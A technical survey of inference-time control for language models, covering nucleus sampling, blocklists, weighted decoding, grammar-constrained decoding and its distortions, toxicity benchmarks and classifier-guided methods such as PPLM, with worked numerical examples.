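# Controlling language models at inference time, from word bans to activation steering

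## How a language model produces text and where it can be controlled

A language model is a neural network that takes a text and produces a probability for every possible next piece. A program picks one piece, adds it to the end and runs the network again. Inference-time control methods intervene in this loop ("inference" means running a trained model, as opposed to training it). An engineer may forbid certain words, shift the probabilities using another model, or alter the numbers the network computes as it runs, all without changing the trained model. The property the engineer wants to add to the text or keep out of it, such as a positive tone, a topic or toxicity, is called the attribute.

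*Controllable Text Generation for Large Language Models*, a survey by Liang, Wang and colleagues (2024), defines the goal as a change to one formula. An ordinary model gives $p(x_i \mid x_{<i})$, the probability of the next piece of text given everything before it. A controlled model should give $p(x_i \mid x_{<i}, C)$, where $C$ stands for the desired attributes. The text should also stay as readable as before, and most of the difficulty comes from meeting both requirements at once.

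### From tokens to a choice

The pieces are tokens: words, fragments of words and punctuation marks from a fixed vocabulary. GPT-2, an OpenAI model from 2019 on which researchers tried out many of the early control methods, has a vocabulary of 50,257 tokens. For each of them the network computes a raw score, the logit, and the softmax function turns the logits into probabilities:

$$p(v) = \frac{e^{u_v}}{\sum_w e^{u_w}}$$

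Here $u_v$ is the logit of token $v$, and the sum runs over the vocabulary. The probabilities depend only on the differences between logits, so adding 5 to every logit leaves them unchanged. Adding 1 to a single logit multiplies that token's odds against any other token by $e$, about 2.7. The probability of a text is the product of the probabilities of its tokens, each conditional on the tokens before it.

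Suppose that after the words "The service was", a model gives "great" and "slow" a probability of 0.3 each, and "awful" and "fine" 0.2 each. Logits of 0.405 for "great" and "slow" and 0 for "awful" and "fine" would produce these probabilities, because $e^{0.405}$ is about 1.5, $e^0$ is 1, and 1.5 + 1.5 + 1 + 1 = 5. If the aim is positive text, and "great" and "fine" count as positive, the model already succeeds half the time without any control. But "The service was slow" may continue "at first and then wonderful", so positivity is an attribute of the finished text, while the program has to choose one token at a time.

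Holtzman, Buys and colleagues (2019) showed in *The Curious Case of Neural Text Degeneration* that choosing the most likely continuation works badly for open-ended writing. They had a large version of GPT-2 continue a news item about unicorns in the Andes. Beam search, which keeps several partial texts in play and looks for the most probable one, kept repeating the name of a Mexican university. Drawing tokens at random according to their probabilities produced incoherent text. Holtzman and colleagues attributed the incoherence to the tail of the distribution, tens of thousands of tokens that are individually unlikely but together likely enough to turn up often. Once one has turned up, the model must continue from it.

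Their remedy, nucleus sampling (also "top-p"), cuts off the tail. The program takes the smallest set of most likely tokens whose probabilities add up to at least a threshold $p$, rescales them to sum to one, and draws from that set. With $p$ = 0.6 in the toy case, only "great" and "slow" remain, at 0.5 each. With $p$ = 0.9, all four stay, since the top three reach only 0.8. The set therefore shrinks when a few tokens hold most of the probability and grows when it is spread over many, whereas the older top-k sampling always keeps the same number of tokens. Another common adjustment is to divide all logits by a constant, the temperature, before the softmax. At a temperature of 0.5, "great" and "slow" rise to about 0.35 each and the other two fall to about 0.15 each.

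None of these settings depends on what words mean, so the 0.6 nucleus discards "fine" along with "awful". The settings still affect control, however. If the program cuts the tail before it boosts positive words, the boost can't restore "fine".

### Layers and the residual stream

Nearly all current language models are transformers. Ferrando, Sarti and colleagues (2024), in *A Primer on the Inner Workings of Transformer-based Language Models*, set out the computation in a form that suits the study of control. The network first looks up a vector, the embedding, for each token of the input. That vector then passes through a stack of layers, and each layer makes two additions to it:

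$$x_i^{\text{mid}} = x_i^{l-1} + \text{Attn}^l(x_1^{l-1}, \dots, x_i^{l-1})$$

$$x_i^{l} = x_i^{\text{mid}} + \text{FFN}^l(x_i^{\text{mid}})$$

The subscript $i$ is the token's position, and $l$ is the layer. The attention block, Attn, brings in information from earlier positions. It compares a "query" vector for the current token with a "key" vector for each position up to and including its own, turns the matches into weights, and uses those weights to sum the positions' "value" vectors. The feed-forward block, FFN, transforms the result at each position separately. After the last layer, the network multiplies the vector at the final position by the unembedding matrix, which has one column per vocabulary token, to get the logits.

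*A Mathematical Framework for Transformer Circuits* (Elhage, Nanda and colleagues, 2021) calls the running vector the residual stream. At any depth, it is the original embedding plus the outputs of all the layers so far. Its width ranges from hundreds of numbers in small models to tens of thousands in large ones. An activation is a vector the network computes at a given layer and token position, and the activation that matters most for control is the residual stream at that point.

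Layers only add to the stream, so anything added at one layer remains available to all later layers unless one of them cancels it. This is why adding a vector halfway up the network can change the output. Elhage and colleagues saw hints that some components cancel earlier contributions by adding their negative. The effect of an added vector on the logits is hard to predict from its size, and doubling the vector may not double the effect, because the feed-forward blocks are non-linear and transformers rescale the stream at several points (layer normalization).

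### The policy, and three places to intervene

A model's weights determine a probability distribution over outputs for any input. Researchers call this the policy, a reinforcement learning term for a rule that gives the probability of each action in each situation. In a language model, the situation is the text so far and the action is the next token. *Fine-Tuning Language Models from Human Preferences* (Ziegler, Stiennon et al., 2019) uses the term this way to describe training GPT-2 on human judgments of its output.

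Training changes the weights and with them the policy. A base model has been trained only to predict text, and it treats every input as a document to continue. *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (Lambert, 2025) gives an example from Llama 3.1 405B Base. After "The president of the united states in 2006 was", the model supplies George W. Bush and then rambles through the governor of Florida, an executive order, online gambling law and the calendar for 2009. Developers turn a base model into an instruction-tuned one by training it on examples of instructions and answers, then adjusting it towards responses that people prefer. Nowadays they also add reinforcement learning on tasks with checkable answers. The distinction matters for control because a user can ask an instruction-tuned model for a positive review, but has no equally easy way to get one from a base model.

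Inference-time control leaves the model's weights, and therefore its policy, unchanged. The program instead draws tokens from a different distribution, derived from the policy or from altered activations. Prompting changes only the input, so the program still samples from the policy, which already defines a distribution for every input. An engineer who wants to go beyond prompting can intervene in three places.

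- *The permitted tokens.* Setting a token's logit to minus infinity gives it a probability of zero, and the softmax shares its probability among the rest. In the toy case this could remove awful.
- *The next-token distribution.* Guided decoding raises some logits and lowers others according to an outside signal. The signal may come from a discriminator, which is a classifier that estimates whether a text has the attribute, or from other language models.
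- *The activations.* The program adds a vector to the residual stream, or edits it in some other way, while the network is still computing, so the four logits come out different in the first place.

The points of control differ in how much access to the model they require. *Value Augmented Sampling for Language Model Alignment and Personalization* (2024) presents a method that adjusts the next-token distribution. It needs the model's output probabilities but not necessarily its weights, so it can also work with a proprietary model whose provider exposes logits. Editing activations requires control over the running network.

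### Success, fluency and robustness

The obvious way to measure control is to count the share of generated texts that have the desired attribute, as judged by a classifier or by people. Neither is fully reliable. Ziegler and colleagues agreed with one another only about 60% of the time when they picked the best of four texts, for sentiment and for summaries, where chance would give 25%. They agreed with their hired labelers on sentiment 38% of the time.

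Success alone is cheap, since a program that prints "great" forever has a perfect score. Hence the need to measure fluency, meaning how natural and well-formed the text is. Liang and colleagues illustrate its absence with the answer "Tomatoes need sun water good grow", which is on topic and ungrammatical. Human ratings are the most direct measure, and also slow and expensive, so most studies rely on perplexity as well. For a text of $N$ tokens,

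$$\text{PPL} = \exp\left(-\frac{1}{N}\sum_{i=1}^{N} \log p(x_i \mid x_{<i})\right)$$

A perplexity of 10 means that the model's average uncertainty equals that of a choice among ten equally likely tokens. In the toy case, the single token *great* has a perplexity of 1/0.3, or about 3.3, and *awful* has a perplexity of 5. Researchers use perplexity in two ways that are easy to confuse. They score generated text with a language model to check whether it resembles ordinary prose, or they run the controlled model on human-written text to check whether it still predicts that text well. Text with low perplexity can still be poor, as the repetitive output of beam search shows.

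A third measure, distinct n-grams, detects such repetition. It divides the number of different n-grams, which are runs of $n$ consecutive words, by the total number of n-grams. "The service was great the service was great" contains seven two-word runs, of which four are different, so it scores 4/7. A high score doesn't prove that text is fluent either, because random words would also score very well.

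The last criterion, robustness, is whether a method still succeeds and produces fluent text under conditions it wasn't tuned for. A setting that makes restaurant reviews cheerful may have no effect on political news, or may work on one model and garble the output of another. A single average can hide this if the method works well on some prompts and backfires on others.

It also helps to know how far a method has moved the model from its original behaviour. The usual measure is the Kullback–Leibler (KL) divergence. For a controlled distribution $q$ and the original next-token distribution $p$,

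$$\text{KL}(q \,\|\, p) = \sum_v q(v) \log \frac{q(v)}{p(v)}$$

The divergence is zero when the two distributions are identical and grows as $q$ gives more probability to tokens that are unlikely under $p$. If control changes the toy distribution to *great* 0.6 and *fine* 0.4, both probabilities have doubled, so the divergence is log 2, about 0.69. A distribution that always gives *great* is no more positive by the earlier count, but its divergence is log(1/0.3), about 1.20. Changing the distribution to *slow* 0.6 and *awful* 0.4 would also give 0.69, because the divergence does not depend on whether the change is towards positive or negative words. The divergence is also not symmetric. Swapping $q$ and $p$ in the formula gives infinity in all these cases, because the controlled distribution gives zero probability to tokens that are possible under the original.

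Ziegler and colleagues trained a small GPT-2 model to continue passages of fiction. Its reward came from a classifier of positive and negative reviews, minus a penalty proportional to the divergence from the original model. The further they let the model diverge, the higher the reward and the less natural the text. That experiment changed the weights, but controlling a frozen model raises the same concern, so *Controlled Decoding from Language Models* (2023) penalizes the divergence at each token during generation.

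### RealToxicityPrompts

The field settled early on a common test for toxicity. Gehman, Gururangan and colleagues (2020) built *RealToxicityPrompts* from 100,000 English sentences found on web pages linked on Reddit. They scored sentences with Perspective API, a free toxicity classifier from Google's subsidiary Jigsaw, and drew 25,000 from each quarter of its 0-to-1 scale. They then cut each sentence in half and used the first half, about twelve tokens on average, as the prompt. Of these prompts, 21,744 were toxic (a score above 0.5) and 77,272 were not. The non-toxic prompts are more informative because they show whether a model produces toxic text even when the prompt is not toxic.

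The model under test writes 25 continuations of each prompt, of up to 20 tokens each, usually by nucleus sampling with $p$ = 0.9. Perspective scores every continuation, and two figures sum up the results:

- *Expected maximum toxicity* is the highest score among the 25 continuations of a prompt, averaged over all prompts.
- *Toxicity probability* is the share of prompts for which at least one of the 25 continuations scores 0.5 or more.

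Both metrics describe the worst case among a prompt's 25 continuations. A prompt with 24 harmless continuations and one that scores 0.9 adds 0.9 to the average and counts as toxic. If each continuation independently had a 3% chance of being toxic, the chance of at least one in 25 would be $1 - 0.97^{25}$, or 53%. So a model can have a toxicity probability of one half even if nearly all its continuations are inoffensive. Both figures also rise with the number of continuations, so comparisons need care when a method is too slow to generate all 25. Gehman and colleagues drew only 10 per prompt for one method that took 14 seconds per continuation, compared with 0.2 seconds for plain GPT-2.

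The benchmark's results depend on its classifier. Gehman and colleagues compared the classifier's scores with their own judgments and found a correlation of 0.83 on text written by people but only 0.65 on text generated by GPT-2, which is the kind of text the benchmark scores. They also warned that such classifiers rely on swearwords and overrate the toxicity of African American English and of sentences that mention a minority identity. They treated the score as a probability of toxicity. Hartmann, Tonneau and colleagues (2026), in *Bye Bye Perspective API*, dispute this because Jigsaw normalized the scores on an artificial dataset in which half the examples were toxic.

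The classifier also changed over time. In *On the Challenges of Using Black-Box APIs for Toxicity Evaluation in Research*, Pozzobon, Ermis and colleagues (2023) rescored the same prompts in February 2023 and found 11,676 toxic ones, little more than half the original number. A method tested in 2023 could look better than one from 2020 only because the classifier had changed, so a fair comparison requires scoring both sets of texts at the same time. This will soon be impossible with Perspective, which will shut down on December 31, 2026, according to Jigsaw's *Sunset Announcement and Transition Period*. Hartmann and colleagues also point out that some control methods learned what counts as toxic from Perspective's labels and were then evaluated with Perspective, a problem that rescoring could not have fixed.

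## Banning and boosting words, up to 2019, and the constraints in use today

The simplest form of control is the blocklist, which sets the logit of every forbidden token to minus infinity before each draw, so that none of them can be drawn. In the toy case of "The service was", banning "awful" leaves words with a total probability of 0.8, and dividing by 0.8 gives 0.375 for "great", 0.375 for "slow" and 0.25 for "fine". The ban therefore raises the probability of "slow" from 0.3 to 0.375.

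A longer list of banned words helps only to a limited extent, because ordinary words can also form an insult. When Gehman and colleagues stopped GPT-2 from using the words on a public list of profanity, slurs and swearwords, its toxicity probability on non-toxic prompts fell only from 0.48 to 0.43.

Even banning a single word takes care, because many words span several tokens. Suppose the vocabulary has no token for "dreadful", and the model writes it as "dread" followed by "ful". Banning "ful" everywhere could also block "hopeful" and "useful", so the program has to ban it only right after "dread". By then "dread" is already in the text, and the model must continue with "dreaded" or some odd fragment. The same letters can also come from other tokens, such as "dre" and "adful", and GPT-2 has different tokens for a word with and without a space in front. A complete ban must cover all of these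 variants, as well as capitals and plurals.

### Boosting words

A gentler method, weighted decoding, adds a bonus to the score of each wanted word:

$$\text{score}(v) = \log p(v \mid x_{<i}) + \alpha f(v)$$

Here $f(v)$ is 1 if token $v$ is on the list and 0 otherwise, and $\alpha$ is the control strength. A negative $\alpha$ makes the listed words less likely, and a blocklist is the limit as $\alpha$ goes to $-\infty$. With "great" and "fine" on the list, $\alpha = 1$ raises their combined probability in the toy case from 50% to 73%, and $\alpha = 3$ raises it to 95%.

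In 2017, Ghazvininejad and colleagues used weighted decoding in Hafez, an interactive poetry generator. A user supplied a topic and set weights for features such as topical words, sentiment, alliteration and word length. The system enforced metre and rhyme separately, as hard rules. In 2019, See and colleagues applied weighted decoding to a chatbot, for example favouring rare words to make its replies more specific. Moderate weights worked, but extreme ones produced disfluent strings of rare words.

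This happens because the formula adds the same bonus at every position, whether or not the word fits there. If the model gives "great" a probability of 0.1% at a position where it would be ungrammatical, $\alpha$ = 3 raises that to a tolerable 2%, but $\alpha$ = 7 raises it to 52%. A weight large enough to produce the word where it fits but has a low probability may therefore also produce it where it doesn't fit.

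Vocabulary shifting replaces the handmade list with learned values. Gehman and colleagues used documents labeled toxic or non-toxic to learn two values for each token in GPT-2's vocabulary, one for its association with toxicity and one for its association with non-toxicity. During generation they added $\beta W \cdot t$ to the logits, where $W$ holds these associations, $t$ encodes the desired direction and $\beta$, which they set to 3, is the control strength. The shift varies in strength by token and covers the whole vocabulary, so nobody has to list every bad word in advance. But it still ignores context, so a version for sentiment would penalize "slow" equally in "slow service" and "slow-cooked lamb".

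### Forcing words in

Some tasks require a particular word to appear, such as a company's official term in a translation. Gârbacea and Mei (2022), in *Why is constrained neural language generation particularly challenging?*, distinguish soft constraints, where the text only has to be related to the given words, from hard ones, where it must contain them. Soft constraints are easier to build in, but some of them get lost during generation, especially when there are several loosely related words. Hard constraints are difficult to enforce because the program generates text from left to right and has no easy way to reserve a place for a word later in the sentence.

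Lexically constrained beam search, which Hokamp and Liu described in 2017, tries required words at many positions in the text. At each step, every partial text can continue either with a token the model finds likely or with the next token of a required word. A forced word usually lowers a text's probability, so an ordinary beam search would soon discard the texts that contain it. The algorithm therefore groups partial texts by how many required tokens they have covered, compares them only within each group, and accepts a finished text only if it contains all the required tokens. In the original version, the computation grew with the number of required tokens. Post and Vilar avoided this in 2018 by dividing one beam of fixed size among the groups. The required words are certain to appear, but the sentence around them may read badly.

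### Why masking differs from conditioning

Banning tokens step by step, also called masking, can distort the probabilities of whole texts. Suppose a model starts its answer with A (probability 0.9) or B (0.1), and only some endings are allowed. The probability that the model produces an allowed ending is 0.01 after A and 0.9 after B. The mask removes a token only if no allowed text can follow it, so it leaves both openings in place. The answer therefore still starts with A 90% of the time, and the mask then forces a kind of ending that the model would have produced only 1% of the time after A.

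True conditioning gives a very different result. Suppose the model writes 1,000 answers freely and the program discards those with a forbidden ending. About 900 answers open with A, of which the program keeps 9, and 100 open with B, of which it keeps 90. Only 9% of the 99 remaining answers open with A. This procedure, called rejection sampling, is exact but wasteful. It takes ten attempts per usable answer here and could take millions for a long, strictly formatted document.

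To get the same result token by token, the program would have to multiply each token's probability by the chance that the model, unconstrained from that point, would produce an allowed ending. This is an instance of Bayes' rule, which classifier guidance also uses. The products are 0.9 × 0.01 for A and 0.1 × 0.9 for B, the same ratio of 1 to 10. The mask in effect replaces the chance of an allowed ending with 1 whenever it is above zero. Computing that chance exactly would require summing over every possible continuation, which is infeasible for a real model.

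### Grammar-constrained decoding

Masking is most widely used today to make models produce text that other software can read. When a model calls a tool or fills in a database record, its output usually has to be valid JSON, a data format that organizes named fields and values in nested braces. Often it also has to follow a schema that lists the permitted fields. Grammar-constrained decoding enforces these rules with a blocklist that changes at every step. A parser tracks the text so far, determines which tokens could still lead to a valid document, and masks the rest. For example, a JSON object or list can only start with an opening brace or bracket.

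Enforcing a grammar is complicated because a model's tokens don't line up with the grammar's symbols. A single token may contain a closing quotation mark, a comma and the start of the next field. *Flexible and Efficient Grammar-Constrained Decoding* (Park, Zhou and D'Antoni, 2025) presented a way to work out these alignments in advance 17.71 times faster than earlier methods.

The guarantee doesn't cover output that is cut off by the token limit. Dang, Song and colleagues (2026), in *Mitigating Bias in Locally Constrained Decoding via Tractable Proposals*, point out that a model can keep opening braces, each of them permitted, until it reaches the limit with none of them closed. To their knowledge, all the common systems have this weakness, including the open-source tools Outlines and XGrammar and OpenAI's commercial service. *Correctness-Guaranteed Code Generation via Constrained Decoding*,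 a 2025 paper on program code, reports that smaller models fall into this kind of endless repetition more often. Dang and colleagues fix the problem for any constraint that can be expressed as a finite automaton (a machine with a fixed set of states and rules for moving between them). Their program works backward from the last permitted token to compute which states can still reach a valid end in the remaining steps, and masks every token that leads to any other state.

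The distortion from the A/B example also appears in practice. In *Grammar-Aligned Decoding*, Park, Wang and colleagues (2024) asked Mixtral-8x7B-Instruct for a binary string ending in 1, and it complied about 90% of the time. When they imposed a grammar that accepts only 00000 and any five-digit binary string starting with 1, just 30% of the strings ended in 1. The model gives 0 and 1 about equal probability as the first digit, and after a 0 the mask allows only 00000, which doesn't end in 1 as the prompt asked. *The Parser Already Knows* (2026) analyzes the same grammar for a model that assigns equal probability to all 17 valid strings. The string 00000 should then have a probability of 1/17, but masking gives it 1/2.

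*The Hidden Cost of Structured Generation in LLMs* (2026) measures the distortion at a single step by the KL divergence between the masked and original distributions. If the permitted tokens together hold a share $a$ of the model's probability, the divergence is $\log(1/a)$, so a mask changes little when those tokens were already likely. The ban on "awful" left tokens with 0.8 of the probability, which gives a divergence of 0.22. If the most likely output is a friendly introduction and the required opening brace has a probability of only 0.01, the divergence is 4.6.

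### Correcting the distortion

Park, Wang and colleagues proposed a correction called ASAp, which learns from its own samples. It starts as ordinary masking, with the chance that each permitted opening will lead to an allowed text estimated at 1. After each sample, it lowers these estimates according to how much probability the mask removed along the way. In the A/B case, the first answer will probably open with A. If the ending is a single token, the program then finds that only 0.01 of the probability after A was allowed. For the next answer, A has a weight of 0.009 and B still has 0.1, so A's share falls from 90% to about 8%. Once the program has also tried B, A's share settles at the correct 9%.

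They proved that the estimates converge to the true values. In tests on program synthesis and sentence parsing, the outputs became more likely under the original model as sampling went on. But ASAp is slow, and can need thousands of samples before it begins to converge, according to *Constrained Sampling for Language Models Should Be Easy* (2025). *Approximately Aligned Decoding* (2024) explains that the method works well when a few errors account for most of the probability of forbidden outputs. When there are many errors, ASAp has to encounter each one separately and is hardly faster than rejection sampling.

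Sequential Monte Carlo corrects the distortion within a single run. Lew, Zhi-Xuan and colleagues (2023), in *Sequential Monte Carlo Steering of Large Language Models using Probabilistic Programs*, introduced it as a way to steer language models at about the cost of beam search. The program writes several texts in parallel, known as particles, and repeats three steps:

1. It extends each particle by one token under the mask.
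2. It multiplies the particle's weight by the share of probability that the mask left at that step.
3. It redraws the set of particles in proportion to their weights, so that promising texts multiply and unpromising ones disappear.

With ten particles in the A/B case, nine would typically open with A and one with B. At the ending, each A particle gets a weight of 0.01 and the B particle gets 0.9, so the A particles together have 0.09 of the total 0.99, which is the correct 9%. But the method can only reweight particles it has drawn, so it has no effect in the about 35% of runs where all ten open with A.

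Loula, LeBrun and colleagues (2025), in *Syntactic and Semantic Control of Large Language Models via Sequential Monte Carlo*, tested the method with ten particles and added checks that are too slow to run on every possible token, such as simulating a plan or checking that a database column belongs to the right table. When asked to state a planning goal in formal language, Llama 3.1 8B had an accuracy of 6.3% alone, 8.6% with a grammar mask and 41.9% with the full method. For database queries, the figures were 53.1%, 55.9% and 62.0%. Most of the improvement on the planning task came from the extra checks, and Loula and colleagues call the gains from correcting the mask's distortion modest.

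Later work tries to use fewer particles. Dang and colleagues train a hidden Markov model, a much simpler statistical model of text, to imitate the language model. Unlike the language model, it allows an exact calculation of how likely an allowed ending is, so the program can favour B from the start. On function calls, sentences with required keywords and database queries, this method approached the correct distribution with significantly fewer particles than masking did. *GrammarRL* (2026) instead trains the model with the mask switched on, which loses the advantage of leaving the weights unchanged.

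### Do format constraints harm reasoning?

In 2024, Tam and colleagues reported that models reason less accurately when they have to answer in a fixed format such as JSON. The loss could come from the mask, as many researchers believed, or from the request for JSON that developers normally also put in the prompt.

Lee, D'Antoni and Berg-Kirkpatrick (2026), in *The Format Tax*, measured the effect of a format request separately from the effect of a mask. They gave models the same request with and without the mask, testing six open-weight models, whose weights anyone can download, on mathematics, science questions and logic puzzles. The request alone lowered accuracy by an average of 3.9 percentage points, and the mask lowered it by another 1.6. Of 39 combinations of model, task and format with a significant effect, 36 already showed a loss of accuracy without the mask. The mask raised the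 share of valid outputs from 55.7% to 92.2%.

Nguyen, Silva and colleagues (2026), in *Constrained Decoding*, go further and argue that a suitable mask does no harm at all. They hold the model's reasoning fixed and apply the mask only to the final answer. If the schema permits the correct answer $y$, then

$$p_{\text{mask}}(y) = \frac{p(y)}{\prod_t Z_t} \geq p(y)$$

where $Z_t$ is the share of probability that the mask leaves at step $t$ of that answer. No $Z_t$ exceeds 1, so the correct answer can only become more likely. The proof is sound, but it compares masking with no constraint, and not with true conditioning. In the A/B case, suppose the correct answer is B with its allowed ending. Masking raises its probability from 0.09 to 0.1, while conditioning would raise it to 0.91. The proof also doesn't apply when the mask covers the reasoning itself, as it does when a model has to reason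 inside a JSON field.

In experiments with matched prompts and formats, Nguyen and colleagues found that masked models matched or beat unmasked ones. Part of their disagreement with Lee and colleagues comes from scoring. Nguyen and colleagues count an answer as wrong if it doesn't parse, even if it is valid JSON inside a Markdown code block. Gemma 2 9B, asked to do school mathematics in JSON, scored 0% without constraints and 86.7% with them, mainly because hardly any of its unconstrained answers parsed. Lee and colleagues also looked for the answer in malformed output, so their figures are a better guide to reasoning. Nguyen and colleagues' scoring may be more useful to a developer whose software would reject malformed output.

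Some constraints also supply information about the answer. In one of Nguyen and colleagues' tasks, a model had to join the last letters of four names. Requiring valid JSON didn't improve Llama 3 8B's score of 53.6%, but requiring exactly four letters as well raised it to 71.0%. In one example, a model correctly listed the letters o, y, a and a but answered "oya", which the four-letter constraint changed to "oyaa".

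Results for individual models are harder to reconcile. *Capacity, Not Format* (2026) attributes the loss to models working near the limit of their ability. Claude Sonnet 4.6 scored about 89% in every format, while the smaller Claude Haiku 4.5 lost 36 points with structured output. Yet Lee and colleagues found no loss for the same Haiku model on their tasks. Very large models can also lose accuracy. In *Token-Oriented Object Notation vs JSON* (2026), a mask cut the first-attempt accuracy of Hermes-4-405B from 92.5% to 35.0%, but raised another model's from 0% to 75%. A model that usually handles structured output well can still fail on an unfamiliar format. In Lee and colleagues' tests, GPT-5.4 nano lost 59 points on mathematics under an XML grammar because it filled the answer field with placeholders, such as a promise to solve the problem. The average loss of 1.6 points is therefore a poor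 predictor of how a mask will affect a particular model.

Researchers agree more on the remedy, which is to let the model reason freely and constrain only the final answer. When Lee and colleagues had models answer in plain text first and reformat afterward, accuracy improved significantly in 42 of 72 comparisons and worsened in two, but the models used roughly twice as many tokens. Nguyen and colleagues' version switches the mask on partway through a single response and adds fewer than 15 tokens. *The Hidden Cost of Structured Generation in LLMs* uses its formula to give a possible explanation, which is that a model with a free draft already in its context gives more probability to the permitted tokens, so the mask removes less. A 2025 theoretical result by Banerjee and colleagues, which Lee and colleagues cite, also supports reasoning first. It shows that a model confined to a finite set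 of outputs, with no room to reason, can solve only a narrower class of problems.

### Form and meaning

If the model has enough tokens to finish, a mask guarantees that the braces close, the required fields are present and the forbidden strings are absent, however unusual the prompt. No method that only shifts probabilities can guarantee this. But a mask doesn't ensure that the contents are correct. *The Constraint Tax* (2026), which examines small models, calls the dangerous case "wrong answer, valid schema". It is dangerous because software will accept the output without raising an error.

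*The Structured Output Benchmark* (2026) measured valid formatting and correct values separately in 21 models. All of them passed its JSON checks more than 84% of the time, but none filled in more than 80.4% of the values correctly. Enforcing the schema in three models changed value accuracy by between −0.7 and +3.3 points. Tool calls show the same pattern. *Inference for Reasoning Models* (2026) tested whether models chose the right function and arguments. Llama and Mistral models already produced valid calls every time, and a schema made no difference to their accuracy. For Qwen3-8B, a schema raised the share of valid calls by 15.5 points but the share of correct calls by only 5.5. *STAGE* (2026) found that a grammar raised schema validity by three points in the smaller Qwen3-4B and lowered the share of exactly correct outputs by four.

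Banning a word also doesn't necessarily stop a model from conveying its meaning. Nguyen and colleagues asked models to classify film reviews as "Positive" or "Negative", then barred both words and permitted only ten substitutes, such as "Enjoyable" and "Disappointing". Qwen3.5-4B classified 94.6% of the reviews correctly without the ban and still conveyed the right verdict for 85.8% with it.

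## Guiding generation with a classifier, from 2019

Unlike a word list, a classifier can evaluate each word in the context of the text so far. Starting in 2019, researchers used classifiers this way to guide GPT-2's output. Their methods look different but approximate the same formula.

### The shared rule

Let $a$ stand for the attribute. The program needs the probability of the next token among texts that turn out to have the attribute, and Bayes' rule gives it:

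$$p(x_i \mid x_{<i}, a) = \frac{p(x_i \mid x_{<i}) \; p(a \mid x_{\le i})}{p(a \mid x_{<i})}$$

The first factor is the model's own next-token probability. The second, $p(a \mid x_{\le i})$, is the chance that the finished text will have the attribute if the model adds this token and then continues as usual. The denominator is the same for every candidate token, so the program can ignore it and rescale the products to sum to one.

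Suppose a review begins "The service was", and a classifier puts the chance that it is positive at 0.9 if the next word is "great", 0.2 for "slow", 0.05 for "awful" and 0.6 for "fine".

| Next token | Model's probability | Chance of a positive text | Product | Controlled probability |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| great | 0.3 | 0.9 | 0.27 | 0.587 |
| slow | 0.3 | 0.2 | 0.06 | 0.130 |
| awful | 0.2 | 0.05 | 0.01 | 0.022 |
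| fine | 0.2 | 0.6 | 0.12 | 0.261 |

The products add up to 0.46, which is the chance that the model would write a positive review without guidance. "Slow" keeps 13% of the probability because some reviews that begin this way turn out to be positive. The guided distribution has a KL divergence of about 0.31 from the original, compared with 0.69 for removing "slow" and "awful" altogether.

Guiding only this token and leaving the rest to the model would raise the chance of a positive review from 46% to 71%. To raise it further, the program has to apply the rule at every token. If the classifier is exact, this gives the same result as rejection sampling. When the formula is multiplied over all positions, each denominator after the first cancels with the classifier's factor from the previous position. This leaves $p(x)\,p(a \mid x)/p(a)$, the model's distribution restricted to texts with the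 attribute. The same calculation would remove the distortion caused by masks, except that here a learned estimate replaces the sum over all possible continuations.

In logarithms, the rule becomes a form of weighted decoding:

$$\text{score}(v) = \log p(v \mid x_{<i}) + \alpha \log p(a \mid x_{<i}, v)$$

Bayes' rule corresponds to a control strength $\alpha$ of 1. Most methods allow higher values, which give the attribute more weight than Bayes' rule does. At $\alpha = 2$, the probability of "great" rises to 0.742 and that of "slow" falls to 0.037.

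Applying the rule directly takes a lot of compute, because an ordinary classifier would have to process the text once for every token in the vocabulary. The early methods differ mainly in how they avoid this.

### Plug and Play Language Models

Dathathri, Madotto and colleagues (2019), in *Plug and Play Language Models*, changed the model's hidden state instead of scoring candidates. As a transformer generates text, it caches the attention keys and values of earlier positions to avoid recomputing them. Earlier text influences later tokens only through this cache, so their method, PPLM, alters the cache to change what the model writes next without changing the weights.

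PPLM needs an attribute model whose output responds smoothly to changes in the cache. It can be a list of words, in which case $\log p(a)$ is the logarithm of their combined next-token probability. With "great" and "fine" on the list, that starts at log 0.5 in the toy case. It can also be a one-layer classifier of about 4,000 parameters that reads the average of the model's final hidden vectors. For each new token, the program goes through four steps:

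1. It runs the model forward and computes $\log p(a)$.
2. It works backward through the network to find the gradient, the direction in which a small change to the cached keys and values would raise $\log p(a)$ fastest.
3. It moves the cache a short way in that direction, and repeats the process, for 3 to 10 updates in all.
4. It runs the model with the altered cache, blends the new next-token distribution with the original one, and draws a token.

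If $H$ is the cache and $\Delta H$ the accumulated change, each update is

$$\Delta H \leftarrow \Delta H + \alpha \, \frac{\nabla \log p(a \mid H + \Delta H)}{\lVert \nabla \log p(a \mid H + \Delta H) \rVert^{\gamma}}$$

where $\alpha$ sets the size of the step and $\gamma$ controls how far the method evens out large and small gradients. The classifier version has a further complication, because the classifier should judge a text that includes the next token before the program has chosen one. PPLM gives the network a blend of token embeddings, weighted by their current probabilities, as a stand-in.

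Left unchecked, the updates find hidden states that satisfy the classifier but produce nonsense. PPLM has two safeguards against this. One is a penalty on the KL divergence between the altered and original next-token distributions, which the program includes when it computes the gradient. The other is the blending in step 4, a weighted geometric mean:

$$p_{\text{final}}(v) \propto \tilde{p}(v)^{\gamma_{gm}} \; p(v)^{1-\gamma_{gm}}$$

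Here $\tilde{p}$ is the altered distribution, and $\gamma_{gm}$ is usually between 0.8 and 0.95. At 0.9, a token whose probability the updates had raised from one in a million to 0.5 would have a weight of about 0.13 before rescaling, so the blend only partly limits extreme changes.

Dathathri and colleagues compared four versions of the method on a GPT-2 model with 345 million parameters to see which parts mattered. For topics, they generated 420 passages per version, covering seven topics and 20 neutral openings such as "The issue focused". For sentiment, they used 15 openings. Some versions included reranking, in which the program writes several passages, discards repetitive ones and keeps the one with the highest attribute score. Human annotators judged the passages' topic or sentiment and rated their fluency from 1 to 5.

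| Version | On topic | Fluency, topic task | Right sentiment | Fluency, sentiment task |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-2 alone | 11.1% | 3.60 | 19.3% | 3.54 |
| Reranking only | 15.8% | 3.68 | 41.5% | 3.65 |
| Gradient updates only | 46.9% | 3.39 | 39.6% | 2.79 |
| Both | 51.7% | 3.52 | 73.7% | 3.29 |

Dathathri and colleagues concluded from the topic results that shifting the hidden states is more effective than reweighting the output. They also tried a simple weighted decoding method that multiplied the probability of every listed word by 11. With that method, 35.7% of passages were on topic, compared with 47.8% for full PPLM in the same test. PPLM also produced related words that weren't on the list. In one passage steered towards science, "question" and "philosophers" appeared before the first listed word, "laws".

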